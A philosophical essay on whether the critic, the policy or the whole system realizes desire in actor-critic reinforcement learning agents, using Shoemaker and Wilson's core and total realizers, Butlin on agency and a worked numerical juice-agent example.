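# Core and total realizers of desire in actor-critic agents

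## Desire, functional roles and the parts of an actor-critic agent

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that builds agents, which are programs that try out actions, receive numerical rewards and gradually shift toward the actions that bring more reward. Many of these agents have an actor-critic design. One learned component, the policy (or actor), picks the actions, and another, the critic, estimates how much reward lies ahead. Some agents also have a world model, which predicts what will follow from an action. This design makes the philosophical question of whether a machine could have desires unusually concrete, because engineers have already separated and labeled the parts. If an agent has learned to press a button that brings it juice, and it wants the juice, which part of it does the wanting?

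The critic is an obvious candidate, since it holds the estimate that reward follows from the cup. But the policy produces the pressing, and the reward function made juice worth pressing for by assigning reward to it. Or perhaps only the whole agent wants anything, just as a person, rather than a brain region, wants lunch. Choosing among these answers requires a philosophical account of what it is for a part to play the role of a desire, and an engineering account of which component does what, and when.

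### Functional roles and realizers

An alarm clock is anything that takes a time from its owner and makes a noise loud enough to wake a sleeper when that time comes. This pattern of typical causes and effects is the alarm clock's functional role. A spring, gears and a hammer can play this role, and so can a phone's processor and loudspeaker. Whatever plays the role in a particular case is the role's realizer.

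According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004), functionalists in the philosophy of mind likewise hold that what makes something a thought, a desire or a pain is the role it plays in the system that contains it, whatever its internal constitution. In the entry's running example, a deliberately crude version of the theory defines pain as the state that bodily injury tends to cause and that tends to produce anxiety, the belief that something is wrong with the body, the desire to be rid of the state and, unless a stronger desire gets in the way, wincing or moaning. If the stimulation of certain nerve fibers plays this role in humans, it realizes human pain. A silicon state that played the same role could realize pain in an android, so the theory allows machines to have mental states.

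Desires get a similar treatment, as states that have certain causal relations to a system's goals and needs and that combine with beliefs to produce behavior. In the entry's example, Blanca wants some coffee and is disposed to order it when someone offers it, if she has no stronger desire to avoid coffee. That condition is important because we can't say what a desire for coffee does without mentioning what else the person wants and believes.

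David Lewis developed the usual way of handling this in 1972, building on a technique of Frank Ramsey's. His method joins all of a psychological theory's claims about pains, beliefs, desires and other mental states into one long sentence, and replaces each mental term with a variable. A creature has those mental states if and only if it has inner states that are related to each other, to stimuli and to behavior in the way the sentence describes. Because the method defines the states together, no state can play the role of a desire in isolation.

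An earlier version of functionalism, which Hilary Putnam developed in the 1960s, identified mental states with the states in the program table of an idealized computer. Those are states of the whole machine at a moment, so it makes little sense to ask which part of the machine has the desire. On Lewis's method, the members of the family can be states of different parts, so the question about the juice has a clear meaning. This contrast is an inference from how the two methods work. Functionalists also disagree over whether pain is the state that plays the role or the more abstract property of having some state that plays it. The question about the juice arises on both views, since someone who holds the first will ask which state the desire is, and someone who holds the second will ask which state gives the agent the abstract property.

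There are broadly two answers. On the single-component view, one part of the agent, usually the critic, realizes its desires. The other parts may supply that part with information or carry its effects into action, but they are not part of the desire, just as the arm that reaches for a glass is not part of the thirst.

On the distributed view, several parts of an actor-critic agent together realize its desires. Without a policy, the critic's estimates would not produce any action, and the policy gets its tendencies from the critic, so neither plays the role of a desire by itself.

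Someone who favors a single component need not pick the critic. *Do Artificial Reinforcement-Learning Agents Matter Morally?* (2014) distinguishes liking, learning and wanting, as researchers on animal motivation do, and tentatively suggests a signal for each. Incoming rewards may trigger liking when they become conscious, the difference between predicted and observed reward drives learning, and the agent's "action inclinations" may trigger wanting, depending on the organism's state. In an actor-critic agent, these inclinations are in the policy, not the critic. What triggers wanting need not be the wanting itself, but the suggestion is enough to show that choosing the critic requires an argument.

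Philosophers also distinguish the core realizer of a mental state, the part that plays the crucial causal role, from its total realizer, the wider state that suffices for it. Someone who locates desire in the critic might try to use this distinction to argue that both views are partly right, but whether that works depends on how the agent is built.

### Inside an actor-critic agent

At each step, a reinforcement learning agent receives a description of the current state and picks an action. The environment then returns a numerical reward and a description of the next state.

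The reward function is the rule that assigns a numerical reward to what happens. Textbooks place it in the environment, even when a single computer runs everything, because they treat anything the agent cannot change at will as external. By the same convention, a robot's motors usually fall outside the agent. Haas remarks in *Reinforcement learning* that this causes no trouble for engineers, since a researcher designs the reward to communicate what the agent should achieve. But no outside party awards an animal points for eating an apple, so its rewards must somehow arise within it, and how that happens is still in dispute.

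The policy maps the current state to a probability for each action. In a small agent, it can consist of one stored number per action, called the preference. The softmax formula turns preferences into probabilities by raising the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each preference, then dividing each result by the sum of all the results. Only the differences between preferences matter, so equal preferences give equal probabilities, and adding 1,000 to every preference would not change the agent's behavior. A preference therefore only determines how likely an action is relative to the alternatives, and is not an estimate of reward or of anything else.

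The critic, by contrast, estimates how much reward will follow from each state if the agent goes on behaving as it does, and stores this estimate as the state's value, V. Value and reward can differ, as Haas illustrates with coffee. Drinking the coffee may be rewarding in itself. Grinding the beans almost certainly is not, but it has a high expected value because there is no coffee without it. A discount factor g, between 0 and 1, shrinks a reward for every step of delay, so later rewards count for less than immediate ones.

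Learning runs on the prediction error, d:

d = r + gV(next) − V(now)

Here r is the reward that has just arrived, V(next) is the critic's estimate for the state the agent has just reached, and V(now) is its estimate for the state the agent has just left. If things have turned out better than the critic estimated, d is positive; if worse, it is negative. Because the next estimate stands in for whatever is still to come, d can be computed before the final outcome is known. Haas gives an example from the computer scientist Richard Sutton. On Monday a forecaster puts the chance of rain on Saturday at 90%, and on Tuesday the forecaster revises it to 60%. The method of temporal differences, of which the formula is an instance, lowers Monday's forecast on Tuesday instead of waiting until Saturday to correct it.

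The critic then corrects itself by a fraction a of the error, the learning rate:

V(now) becomes V(now) + a × d

The policy learns from the same number. If d is positive, the preference for the action just taken goes up; if d is negative, it goes down. In the version that follows from the mathematics of softmax, the preference for the chosen action changes by

step × d × (1 − p)

where p is the probability the policy gave to that action and the step is a second learning rate. With two actions, the preference for the other one moves by the same amount in the opposite direction. The change is proportional to d, and it gets smaller as p approaches 1, when there is little probability left to gain.

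The error d trains both the critic and the policy, with different effects. The critic's updates push d toward zero, since a perfect critic's errors would average zero. The policy's updates push behavior toward actions that produce positive errors. The policy never receives the reward by itself, only d, which also includes the critic's estimates. In large agents, neural networks replace the stored values and preferences, and d adjusts the networks' weights, but the critic and policy keep the same roles.

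An actor-critic agent can also have a world model, a learned component that predicts what will follow from an action, typically the next state and sometimes the next reward. An agent with a world model can compare possible futures before it acts, and engineers call such agents model-based. The basic actor-critic agent has no world model, so it is model-free.

### The juice agent

A numerical example with a very small agent illustrates all of this. A light comes on (state 0), and the agent presses one of two buttons. The left button brings a cup of juice (state 1). Pressing it gives no reward, but the agent then drinks the juice, which gives a reward of 1 and ends the trial. The right button gives no reward and ends the trial at once. The discount factor g is 0.9, the critic's learning rate a is 0.5 and the policy's step size is 1. Both values and both preferences start at 0, so the agent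 is at first equally likely to press either button. V(next) counts as 0 when a trial ends, because there is nothing further to estimate.

Suppose that on the first three trials the agent happens to press left each time.

| Trial | State and action | r | gV(next) | V(now) before | d | V(now) after | Preferences after (left / right) | Probability of left after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
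| 1 | Light, press left | 0 | 0.9 × 0 = 0 | 0 | 0 | V(light) = 0 | 0 / 0 | 0.50 |
| 1 | Cup, drink | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | V(cup) = 0.5 | 0 / 0 | 0.50 |
| 2 | Light, press left | 0 | 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 | 0 | 0.45 | V(light) = 0.225 | 0.225 / −0.225 | 0.61 |
| 2 | Cup, drink | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | V(cup) = 0.75 | 0.225 / −0.225 | 0.61 |
| 3 | Light, press left | 0 | 0.9 × 0.75 = 0.675 | 0.225 | 0.45 | V(light) = 0.45 | 0.400 / −0.400 | 0.69 |
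| 3 | Cup, drink | 1 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 | V(cup) = 0.875 | 0.400 / −0.400 | 0.69 |

The preferences change only in the rows for the light. The agent can only drink from the cup, so there is no choice to train there.

On the first trial, the agent gets juice but its policy doesn't change. When the agent presses left, the reward and the critic's estimate for the cup are both 0, so the error is 0 and the preferences stay the same. The juice arrives one step later and raises V(cup) from 0 to 0.5.

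The second trial is the one that matters for the philosophy. The agent presses left again and still gets no reward. But the cup now has a value of 0.5, which the discount reduces to 0.45, so the prediction error is +0.45. Because the policy had given left a probability of 0.5, the update adds half of this error to the preference for left and subtracts the same amount from the preference for right. The policy has started to favor the left button entirely because of the critic's estimate of the cup.

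In the third trial, the error at the light is again 0.675 − 0.225 = 0.45, but left already has a probability of 0.61, so the preference for left rises by only 0.45 × 0.39, or about 0.175. The trial ends with V(cup) at 0.875, V(light) at 0.45 and the probability of left at 0.69. If the agent kept pressing left, V(cup) would approach 1, V(light) would approach 0.9, and the errors would shrink. Learning would then nearly stop, with the preference for left still in place.

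The agent would also have learned from pressing the right button on the fourth trial. The reward would be 0 and the trial would be over, so the error would be 0 + 0 − 0.45 = −0.45. That would lower the preference for right by about 0.31, raise the preference for left by the same amount, and raise the probability of pressing left from 0.69 to about 0.81. Neither button gives a reward when pressed, but the agent learns to tell them apart because the critic has values for the light and the cup.

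The critic, however, plays no part in the choice itself. When the light comes on for a fourth time, the agent selects a button using only the two preferences, 0.400 and −0.400. If someone overwrote V(light) and V(cup) with arbitrary numbers just before the press, the chance of a left press would still be 0.69. The new values would have no effect until the agent computed the next prediction error. The same is true of the standard actor-critic design in general, in which the critic trains the policy but isn't used to select actions. Anyone who locates the agent's desires in the critic has to accept this.

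### Whether such agents are agents at all

The juice agent consists of four stored numbers and a few lines of arithmetic, so it is reasonable to doubt that it wants anything. The discussion below assumes for the sake of argument that actor-critic agents can have desires, since otherwise there would be no desires to locate. This assumption has limited support. Philosophers have argued that reinforcement learning gives a system a modest kind of agency, and agency is at least related to desire.

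Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, aims to justify engineers' use of the word "agent" for systems trained by reinforcement learning but not for those trained by supervised learning, in which the training data supply the correct output for each input. Butlin starts from Fred Dretske's theory that an action is behavior governed by thought. For example, a bird has a visual state that correlates with red pellets. It pecks at some, finds them palatable, and learns to peck whenever it is in that state. For Dretske, the bird's pecking is now an action, because the visual state causes it and does so partly because that state correlates with pellets.

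Butlin thinks this condition is too weak, because AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, also meets it. Training gives AlexNet internal patterns that correlate with pictures of pandas, and the patterns come to cause the output "panda" because of that correlation. But AlexNet pursues no goal. Its outputs don't affect which picture it receives next, and its feedback is the right answer for the picture it has just classified. A reinforcement learner, by contrast, gets only a numerical reward and a new state as feedback, and its actions affect which rewards it can get later. To do well, it must learn how to reach the states from which reward is available.

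According to Butlin, a system is an agent if and only if it matches at least some of its outputs to the inputs it receives, and this matching results from a process that includes learning and is sensitive to instrumental value. A process is sensitive to instrumental value if information about which outputs lead to which further inputs influences it, and if it functions to promote a specific form of feedback over whole episodes of interaction.

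Butlin's main example is DQN, a system that learned to play Atari games at a human level. DQN has no separate policy and takes whichever action has the highest estimated value. But the definition appears to fit the juice agent just as well. In the table's second row for the light, the left press became more probable on a trial where it brought no reward, because it led to a state from which juice was available. Applying the definition to actor-critic agents is an inference, though a short one, because Butlin attributes the same ability to related learning methods, and the juice agent passes credit backward by the same kind of prediction error as DQN.

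The cup is essential here. If the left button squirted juice directly and ended the trial, the juice agent would face a bandit problem, a choice among options that give reward immediately and leave the state of the environment unchanged. Butlin holds that systems for solving bandit problems are not generally agents, because their success does not depend on exploiting how their outputs affect later inputs.

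On this account, agency depends on history. Engineers often stop an agent's learning once it performs well enough, and Butlin counts the frozen system as an agent because its outputs still result from the right kind of process. A juice agent frozen after the third trial would therefore qualify, but a program trained by supervised learning to reproduce its probabilities would not, even though it pressed the same buttons equally often. Some will find this odd and prefer to define action by what happens at the moment of acting, such as reasoning about what to do. Butlin replies that neither AlexNet nor DQN does much reasoning at that moment, so such a definition would not easily separate them. The reply is fair, but it will be convincing only to those who already share the intuition that DQN acts and AlexNet does not. Butlin also accepts, as many will not, that a perfect replica of a human being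 formed by chance in a swamp would not immediately be an agent.

Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, argues that artificial reinforcement learners satisfy plausible conditions for minimal agency, and that those that use a model of the environment to search forward are capable of what may reasonably be called action for reasons. The 2022 paper describes an algorithm of this type, R-Max. It keeps one table of which state each action leads to and another of how much reward to expect in each state. Before acting, it works through the possible sequences of actions to a fixed depth and picks the first action of the most rewarding sequence. In the juice agent's world, such a system would select the left button because its tables connect left with the cup and the cup with reward. The juice agent itself has no record that left leads to the cup. It has a stronger preference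 for left because of its training.

The difference can decide whether the juice agent counts as an agent. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) proposes that the essential property of agency is the ability to make counterfactual models of the outcomes of one's actions. This proposal, which is meant to cover both artificial and natural agents, is stricter than Butlin's, and a purely model-free system would seem to fail it. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024) is more cautious and grants that the requirements for being an intentional, reflective or rational agent are unclear. It still treats reinforcement learning as a good place to start, partly because the same kind of learning is central to agency in humans and other animals. One of its cases is AdA, a system that remembers recent observations, picks up new tasks from a few examples, and learns how its environment behaves as it goes. Doubts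 about an agent with four stored numbers do not automatically apply to a system like AdA.

Being an agent is not the same as having desires, and Butlin's argument is about whole systems. According to the 2022 paper, learning can give a component a function, much as natural selection gave the heart the function of pumping blood. But the heart is not an agent, because goals set standards for what a whole system does. So even if Butlin is right that the juice agent has the goal of getting juice, it remains an open question whether the critic, the policy or some combination of parts realizes a desire for juice.

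## The distinction between core and total realizers

When we ask which part of the juice agent realizes a desire, we assume that one part could do so alone. The philosopher Sydney Shoemaker challenged a similar assumption about pain in "Some Varieties of Functionalism" (1981), where he distinguished the core realization of a mental state from its total realization. Philosophers have since applied the distinction to beliefs, conscious experiences and nonmental properties such as blood pressure.

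The standard example of a realizer is the firing of C-fibers, thin nerve fibers that carry signals of tissue damage to the spinal cord. *Two Views of Realization* (Wilson, 2001) reports Shoemaker's point that C-fiber firing is at best a partial realization of pain. C-fibers alone cannot produce the anxiety, desire for relief and wincing that belong to pain's role. The pain system also includes receptors in the skin, muscles and internal organs, other nerve fibers, neurons in the spinal cord, parts of the brainstem and thalamus, and an area of the cortex. C-fiber firing plays the role of pain only within this wider system. If an accident severs someone's spinal cord, a burn on the leg will still make the C-fibers there fire, but the person will not feel the burn or worry about it.

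### Wilson's definitions

Wilson turns Shoemaker's idea into two definitions that apply to any system, including computational ones. Let H be a property, such as being in pain, and let S be the system that realizes it. Wilson writes "realization" where others write "realizer", but the difference does not matter here.

- A core realization of H is a state of one specific part of S, the part "most readily identifiable as playing a crucial causal role" in producing H or sustaining it.
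- A total realization of H is a state of S that is metaphysically sufficient for H and that contains any given core realization as a proper part.

"Metaphysically sufficient" means that the state guarantees H in every possible situation, not just usually or under the actual laws of nature. A proper part is less than the whole, so a total realization always contains something besides the core. Wilson calls this remainder the non-core part. He takes the idea of a total realization from Shoemaker, but describes the definition of a core realization as his own gloss and does not claim that Shoemaker understood the term in exactly this way.

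Some things are necessary for H but are not states of S. Wilson calls these background conditions. His example is a person whose blood pressure is 120/80, where the system S is the circulatory system.

| Item | Where it belongs | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Clogged arteries and a strong heart | Core realizer | They most obviously determine the pressure |
| The state of the blood, capillaries, arterioles and venules | Non-core part | These also belong to the circulatory system, and the heart and arteries do not fix the pressure without them |
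| Oxygen in the surroundings; the world's continuing to exist | Background conditions | The system could not work without them, but they are not states of it |
| Brown hair; a height of six feet | None of these | They are states of the person but not of the circulatory system, and the system can work without them |

Wilson names only the heart and arteries as the core. The place of the blood and the smaller vessels follows from his definitions.

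A person needs oxygen as much as blood, but Wilson excludes the oxygen in the air from the total realizer because it is outside the circulatory system. By the same reasoning, oxygen that has already entered the blood would belong to the non-core part. Whether something is a non-core part or a background condition therefore depends on where the system ends, and Wilson argues that some systems extend beyond the individual. He also offers a rough test for telling non-core parts from background conditions. Physiologists can be expected to refine our picture of the core and total realizers of blood pressure, but they have little to add about its background conditions.

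### Why a core realizer is not sufficient

Physicalists hold that everything mental is ultimately physical. Many of them accept what Wilson calls the sufficiency thesis, which is that realizers are metaphysically sufficient for the properties or states they realize.

The thesis comes partly from the identity theory of the 1950s, according to which pain is identical to a type of brain state. If so, that state is both necessary and sufficient for pain. Functionalists, who allow for pain in androids, gave up the claim that any particular brain state is necessary but kept the claim that the right one is sufficient. Giving up sufficiency as well would be a problem for a physicalist. If the state that realizes someone's pain could have realized a different mental state had the rest of the world been different, it would not determine which mental state the person is in.

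Core realizers do not satisfy the sufficiency thesis. The C-fibers below a severed spinal cord can be in exactly the state they were in before the injury, yet there is no pain. Wilson thinks no one really believes that core realizers are sufficient, even though they are what philosophers usually mention when they discuss realization.

Research on consciousness provides a better-studied example. In *Consciousness, accessibility, and the mesh between psychology and neuroscience* (2007), the philosopher Ned Block discusses the fusiform face area, a region at the bottom of the temporal lobe. In some experiments, subjects look at a face with one eye and a house with the other. They see the face for a few seconds, then the house, then the face again. Activity in the fusiform face area rises when they see the face and falls when they see the house, although the pictures never change. The region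 is therefore a good candidate for the core neural basis of seeing a face. But Block has never heard anyone suggest that it would have experiences if someone kept it alive in a bottle. David Chalmers makes the same point about other brain regions in *What is a Neural Correlate of Consciousness?*

It can be hard to tell whether a core realizer is incomplete or some other part of the total realizer is missing. Block describes a patient, G.K., whose brain injury prevents him from reporting an object on his left when there is another on his right. When a face appeared on the left and G.K. denied seeing it, his fusiform face area responded almost as strongly as when he did report a face. Perhaps he experienced the face without knowing it, perhaps the fusiform face area is only part of the core, or perhaps the core was complete and some other part of the total neural basis was missing. G.K. would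 fail to report a face in all three cases, so we can't use his report to tell which is right. Similarly, an engineer who found a high value for juice in an agent's critic would not know from this that the agent wanted juice, even if the critic were the core realizer of its desires.

Wilson admits that, strictly speaking, the total realizer suffices for H only together with the background conditions, since without them there would be no functioning system.

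Sufficiency is also easy to achieve. The state of a person's whole brain is sufficient for that person's pain, as Chalmers points out, but it includes much that has nothing to do with pain. Chalmers considers requiring a minimal system, one that would no longer be sufficient if it lost any of its parts. Even this requirement needs adjusting when a brain stores the same information several times, because each copy might be sufficient without the others. Wilson's definition of a total realization does not require minimality, so a total realizer may contain parts that contribute nothing to the mental state. Being part of a total realizer is therefore only weak evidence that a component matters.

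### How the core depends on what we ask

According to Wilson, a core realization is the part whose causal contribution stands out most to us, so what counts as the core depends partly on the questions we ask, what we already know, and our perceptual and conceptual abilities.

Blood pressure shows how people could agree on every fact about how the circulatory system works and still disagree about the core, although Wilson does not use the example for this purpose. Intuitively, the heart and arteries matter most. A physiologist might well include the arterioles, the small vessels between the arteries and the capillaries, because physiology textbooks attribute most of the resistance to blood flow to them. A doctor whose patient has just lost a lot of blood would think first of the volume of blood that remains.

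Wilson denies that total realizers depend on us in the same way. One could define a total realization of H as a state of S that is sufficient for H, without mentioning a core, and whether a state is sufficient doesn't depend on anyone's interests. Pain can still have many total realizers, even for the same C-fiber firing, because the pain system is complex and the rest of it can be in various states that would complete the realization.

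An obvious objection is that people choose which system to consider. Wilson replies that we discover rather than invent what makes up the digestive system, and that the same goes for cognitive systems. He grants that two systems could in principle be equally good candidates for realizing a property, but he expects such cases to be rare. This is plausible for organs but less obviously true of artificial agents, since only a convention places the reward function outside the agent.

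This is important to Wilson because he is a realist about mental states. If total realizers also varied with our interests, mental states would begin to look like something we merely ascribe to people.

### Total realizers when a whole theory defines the mind

The pain system is only part of the nervous system, so on Wilson's definition the total realizer of pain can be fairly small. Functionalists who define mental states by David Lewis's method are committed to a much larger one.

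The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy applies this method, also called the Ramsey-Lewis method, to the crude theory of pain. In plain English, the result is:

There are states x, y, z and w such that bodily injury tends to cause x, x tends to produce y, z and w, and x tends to produce wincing or moaning.

Here x stands for pain, y for the belief that something is wrong with the body, z for the desire to be rid of the pain, and w for anxiety. The sentence contains no mental terms, so it can define them without circularity. Pain is whatever fills the x role when the whole sentence is true.

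A serious theory would also have to describe what y, z and w do. Because beliefs and desires interact with almost everything else in the mind, the sentence would have to cover all of psychology. Wilson concludes that, on this method, the total realizer of any one mental state consists of its core realizer together with the realization of the complete theory.

The total realizers of a person's mental states therefore have nearly everything in common. The total realizer of Blanca's desire for coffee includes whatever realizes her beliefs, pains and fears, and the total realizer of any of her fears includes whatever realizes her desire for coffee. Only the cores differ, so a list of what each total realizer contains would not show what distinguishes the desire from the fear.

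A made-up theory of the juice agent makes this easier to see:

There are states x and y such that drinking juice tends to cause x, x tends to strengthen y when the agent presses left, and y tends to make the agent press left when the light comes on.

After the third trial, the critic's value for the cup, 0.875, fits the description of x. The policy's preference for left, 0.400 against −0.400 for right, fits the description of y. The total realizers of these two mental states have the same contents, which include the value, the preferences, and the procedure that updates them. This example does not show that x is a desire, since the word "desire" does not appear in the theory.

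Wilson argues that trying to keep total realizers small by defining pain with a theory of pain alone, and belief with a theory of belief alone, will almost certainly fail, because each theory will include terms from the other. Georges Rey makes the less ambitious proposal of defining a mental state by its relations to a small cluster of others. Desire, for instance, would be defined by its relations to belief, perception, behavior and other desires. This would make the total realizer of a desire considerably smaller, but beliefs and desires would still appear in each other's total realizers.

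Lewis himself relaxed the method in a different way, by requiring only that most of the theory's claims hold. Some of what people commonly say about the mind is surely false, and if the whole sentence had to be true, a single error would mean that no one had any mental states. Under the weaker requirement, an artificial agent could lack a few of the usual connections between desire and other states and still have desires, but the requirement does not determine which connections it can lack.

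### Defining the core by what is unique to it

Pober (2022), in *Reduce Them All*, defines a core realizer as "the part of the realizer unique to that phenomenon". Pober takes the distinction between core and total from Block, who treats the core neural basis of an experience as the part that distinguishes that experience from others.

Pober illustrates the definition with belief. In everyday terms, perception produces beliefs, and beliefs combine with desires to produce behavior. In humans, this might involve systems such as one that merges information from different senses and others that plan and carry out movements. All of these systems belong to the total realizer of the everyday role of belief. Because they also serve other functions, Pober excludes them and identifies whatever is left as the core realizer.

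This procedure suits the Ramsey-Lewis method well. If total realizers share nearly all of their contents, the natural way to find the core of any one state is to subtract what its total realizer shares with the others.

Wilson's core and Pober's core will often be the same, as they seem to be for the fusiform face area. But a part can be crucial to something without being unique to it. The heart is crucial to blood pressure, but it is just as crucial to a person's pulse, so on Pober's definition it would not be the core realizer of either. Similarly, a phone used as an alarm clock needs its processor and loudspeaker to wake the sleeper, but it also uses them for calls and music. Only the stored wake-up time and the instructions that compare it with the clock are unique to the alarm. On Wilson's definition, the loudspeaker might still be the core if someone wanted to know why the alarm was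 so loud.

Uniqueness appears to depend less on our interests than salience does, since the phone either uses its loudspeaker for something besides the alarm or doesn't, whatever our interests. But even uniqueness depends on what we compare. The fusiform face area distinguishes seeing a face from seeing a house, but it would be the wrong place to look for the difference between seeing a face and being under general anesthesia. Block cites evidence that different anesthetics all work by disabling connections to the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain, and that those connections are part of a neural background that all experiences share. When the comparison is with an anesthetized brain, this shared background is the distinctive part.

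The subtraction may also leave nothing. If every part of a brain that contributes to belief also contributes to something else, belief has no core realizer in Pober's sense, although it may still have one in Wilson's. Pober's example of belief assumes that a distinct state remains.

### Which of these is the mental state itself

None of these definitions determines whether pain is the core realizer, the total realizer or something else. Functionalists disagree, and the answer affects what it would mean to say that the critic is the juice agent's desire.

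Role functionalists identify pain with the higher-order property of having some state that plays pain's role. On this view, neither the core realizer nor the total realizer is the pain. They explain why someone has the property, but the property belongs to the person. Wilson likewise holds that the individual perceives, not the visual system, even though the visual system is damaged when someone loses the ability to recognize objects. A role functionalist would therefore say that the whole agent wants juice, and could accept almost any account of how its components contribute.

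Lewis identified pain with the state that occupies the role. In a 1966 passage that Pober quotes, Lewis argued that typical causes and effects define an experience, that certain physical states in fact have those causes and effects, and that those physical states must therefore be the experiences. The argument is valid, but a role functionalist would reject its first step as Lewis understood it and say that the causes and effects define the higher-order property.

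Block (2001), in *Paradox and cross purposes in recent work on consciousness*, describes a parallel division over consciousness, which functionalists identify with a role and physicalists with whatever implements the role. This classification puts Lewis with the physicalists, although he is usually counted among the founders of functionalism. His view has a well-known problem. If one physical state occupies the role of pain in humans and another does so in Martians, then human pain and Martian pain are different states, and Lewis has to explain what makes both of them pain. Role functionalists can answer that humans and Martians share the higher-order property.

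Pober agrees with Lewis that a mental state is something that realizes a role, but holds that the state is the core realizer alone. This claim is part of his hybrid functionalism, which combines two older versions of functionalism that differ over which theory should define the mind. Analytic functionalists use everyday psychology, while psychofunctionalists use scientific psychology, which may include systems that most people have never heard of.

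Pober thinks that scientific definitions exclude too many creatures. His main example, from Block, is Martians who draw the same inferences as humans but first translate every English sentence into a logical notation. If human psychology defined belief, this extra step alone would mean that the Martians had no beliefs. Everyday definitions include the Martians but leave too much unexplained, such as why Martians might be faster than humans at some inferences and slower at others, or why people with Capgras syndrome continue to believe, against all the evidence, that an impostor has replaced someone they love.

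Hybrid functionalism uses both kinds of definition. A belief is a state of the kind that scientific psychology describes, and it counts as a belief because it is the core realizer of the everyday role. The human state and the Martian state work differently, but each is the core realizer of that role, so both are beliefs.

This is probably closer to Lewis's view than Pober suggests. In the sentence about pain, x stands for one state among several, and C-fiber firing, rather than the entire pain system, presumably fills its place. Lewis's occupant would then be a core realizer in Wilson's sense. Pober takes the occupant to be larger, because the everyday role of belief extends from perception to behavior and the systems in between help fill that role. On either reading, the mental state is part of the system.

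Pober's view that a belief is a core realizer is consistent with core realizers existing where there is no belief. On this view, a state is a belief in virtue of its relation to the everyday role, so a state that is a belief in one system could exist elsewhere without being one. The same physical state in an isolated piece of brain tissue would not be a belief, just as a metal disc with all the markings of a coin is not money if no mint issued it. So even if the core realizer is the belief, one has to examine the rest of the system to find out that it is one.

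Identifying a mental state with its core realizer also requires Pober's definition of a core. Wilson holds that what counts as the core depends on our questions. If a mental state is its core realizer, then which state of a person is the desire for coffee would depend on our questions too, which is the result Wilson wanted to avoid. Defining the core by uniqueness reduces this danger if there is a good reason for choosing one comparison over another. Wilson thinks that identities between core realizers and physical states go only a little way toward identifying the mental with the physical.

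### Do minds share cores the way screens do?

A long-standing objection to the view that mental states are physical states is that if creatures with very different bodies can have the same mental state, that state can't be a single kind of physical state. Pober replies that different creatures may share a core realizer even if everything around it differs.

Pober's example is video displays. An LCD screen and an older cathode-ray tube (CRT) screen are different mechanisms, but according to Pober, both contain a component that displays the image by illuminating pixels. The two screens can be the same kind of thing if a display is this core component, whereas they would be different kinds if a display were the whole mechanism. Pober extends the point to digital projectors and dot-matrix printers. These devices follow similar instructions about which points to fill in, and they fail in similar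 ways, by leaving part of the image blank.

The example is less convincing than it seems. In an LCD screen, each pixel is a small cell of liquid crystal that blocks or transmits light from a lamp behind it. In a CRT screen, a beam of electrons sweeps across a coating that glows where the beam hits it, and the coating of a black-and-white tube isn't divided into pixels at all. Both screens clearly produce a pattern of light and dark points, and Pober would count this as a physical similarity because one can define pixels by their location. But producing such a pattern is very close to a description of what displays do, and the objection was that things that do the same job can differ physically.

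Pober's own test for sameness, which he borrows from Lawrence Shapiro, is whether a physical difference affects how a thing performs its function. Two corkscrews of the same design, one metal and one strong plastic, work in the same way, so they belong to the same kind. A simple corkscrew with one lever and a larger one with two levers work differently, so they belong to different kinds. Blocking light and emitting light seem to be different ways of making a pixel bright or dark, so this test would also put the pixels of the two screens in different kinds.

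Pober's fallback in such cases is to describe the function in finer detail. One could treat blocking light and emitting light as two functions, each with its own kind of physical realizer. This may save the claim that every function ultimately corresponds to something physical. But it gives up the idea that the two screens share a physical core, which the example was meant to show.

Minds may not share a core even if digital displays do. Pober concedes that beliefs in general are less like digital displays than like the much broader category of things that produce words, which includes vocal cords, loudspeakers and handwriting. He doubts that everything in this category shares a mechanism. He thinks it much more likely than not that narrower categories of belief each have a common core, but he accepts that this is an empirical question and that he cannot rule out the alternative.

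Everyone knows what a display is for, so it is easy to say which component performs that function. People do not agree on what desires are for, a further difference between displays and minds that Pober does not discuss. Someone who thinks that desires chiefly move us to act will look for the core among the states that select actions, while someone who thinks that they chiefly determine what we find rewarding will look among the states that drive learning. The juice agent stores its preferences and values separately, so it has a candidate of each kind, and the comparison with displays gives no reason to choose one over the other.

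## Which part of the agent each theory of desire picks out

To find the part of an agent that realizes a desire, we first have to decide what desires do. Wanting something tends to affect people in many ways. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), Nora wants tea, so she typically makes some, feels an urge to make it if she has to wait, finds the thought of tea pleasant, keeps thinking about it, and judges that tea seems like a good idea. Most theories of desire treat one of these effects, or an underlying cause of them, as essential and the rest as common accompaniments.

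Three theories matter most for an actor-critic agent. On the motivational theory, to desire something is to be disposed to bring it about. On the reward theory, to desire something is to treat it as a reward, in the sense that drives learning. On the revised reward theory, to desire something is to expect reward from it. These theories differ even on when the juice agent began to want juice.

| Moment | Reward for drinking | V(cup) | Preferences (left / right) | Theories on which the agent wants juice |
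|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first trial | 1 | 0 | 0 / 0 | Reward |
| After the first trial | 1 | 0.5 | 0 / 0 | Reward, revised reward |
| After the second trial | 1 | 0.75 | 0.225 / −0.225 | Reward, revised reward, motivational |

The reward function favors juice before the agent has tasted any, the critic favors it after one taste, and the policy favors it only from the second trial. The last column is an inference, because philosophers developed these theories for people and animals. Still, we couldn't settle which row marks the start of the agent's desire by measuring it further, because the numbers would be the same whichever theory is correct.

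Holistic theories, including Lewis's, avoid the choice by counting a state as a desire if it has enough of desire's usual causes and effects. A single state in a person might have most of them, but in the juice agent they are divided among the components, so a holistic theory would probably pick out several components together, or none.

### The motivational theory and the policy

The motivational theory is the most widely held of the three. *Defending the motivational theory of desire* (Pineda-Oliva, 2021) starts from its simplest form, in which to desire something is to be disposed to bring it about. Only the preferences in the juice agent's policy dispose it to press one button rather than the other. After the third trial, they make it press left 69% of the time, and pressing left brings about juice. So the simple theory picks out the policy.

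But the simple theory counts too many dispositions as desires. Someone who stutters is disposed to stutter but usually has no desire to. The standard repair adds beliefs to the theory. On Pineda-Oliva's version, someone who desires a thing is disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if their relevant beliefs, perceptions and memories were accurate. A woman who wants a mango will go to the fridge, the store or a friend, depending on where she thinks the mangoes are.

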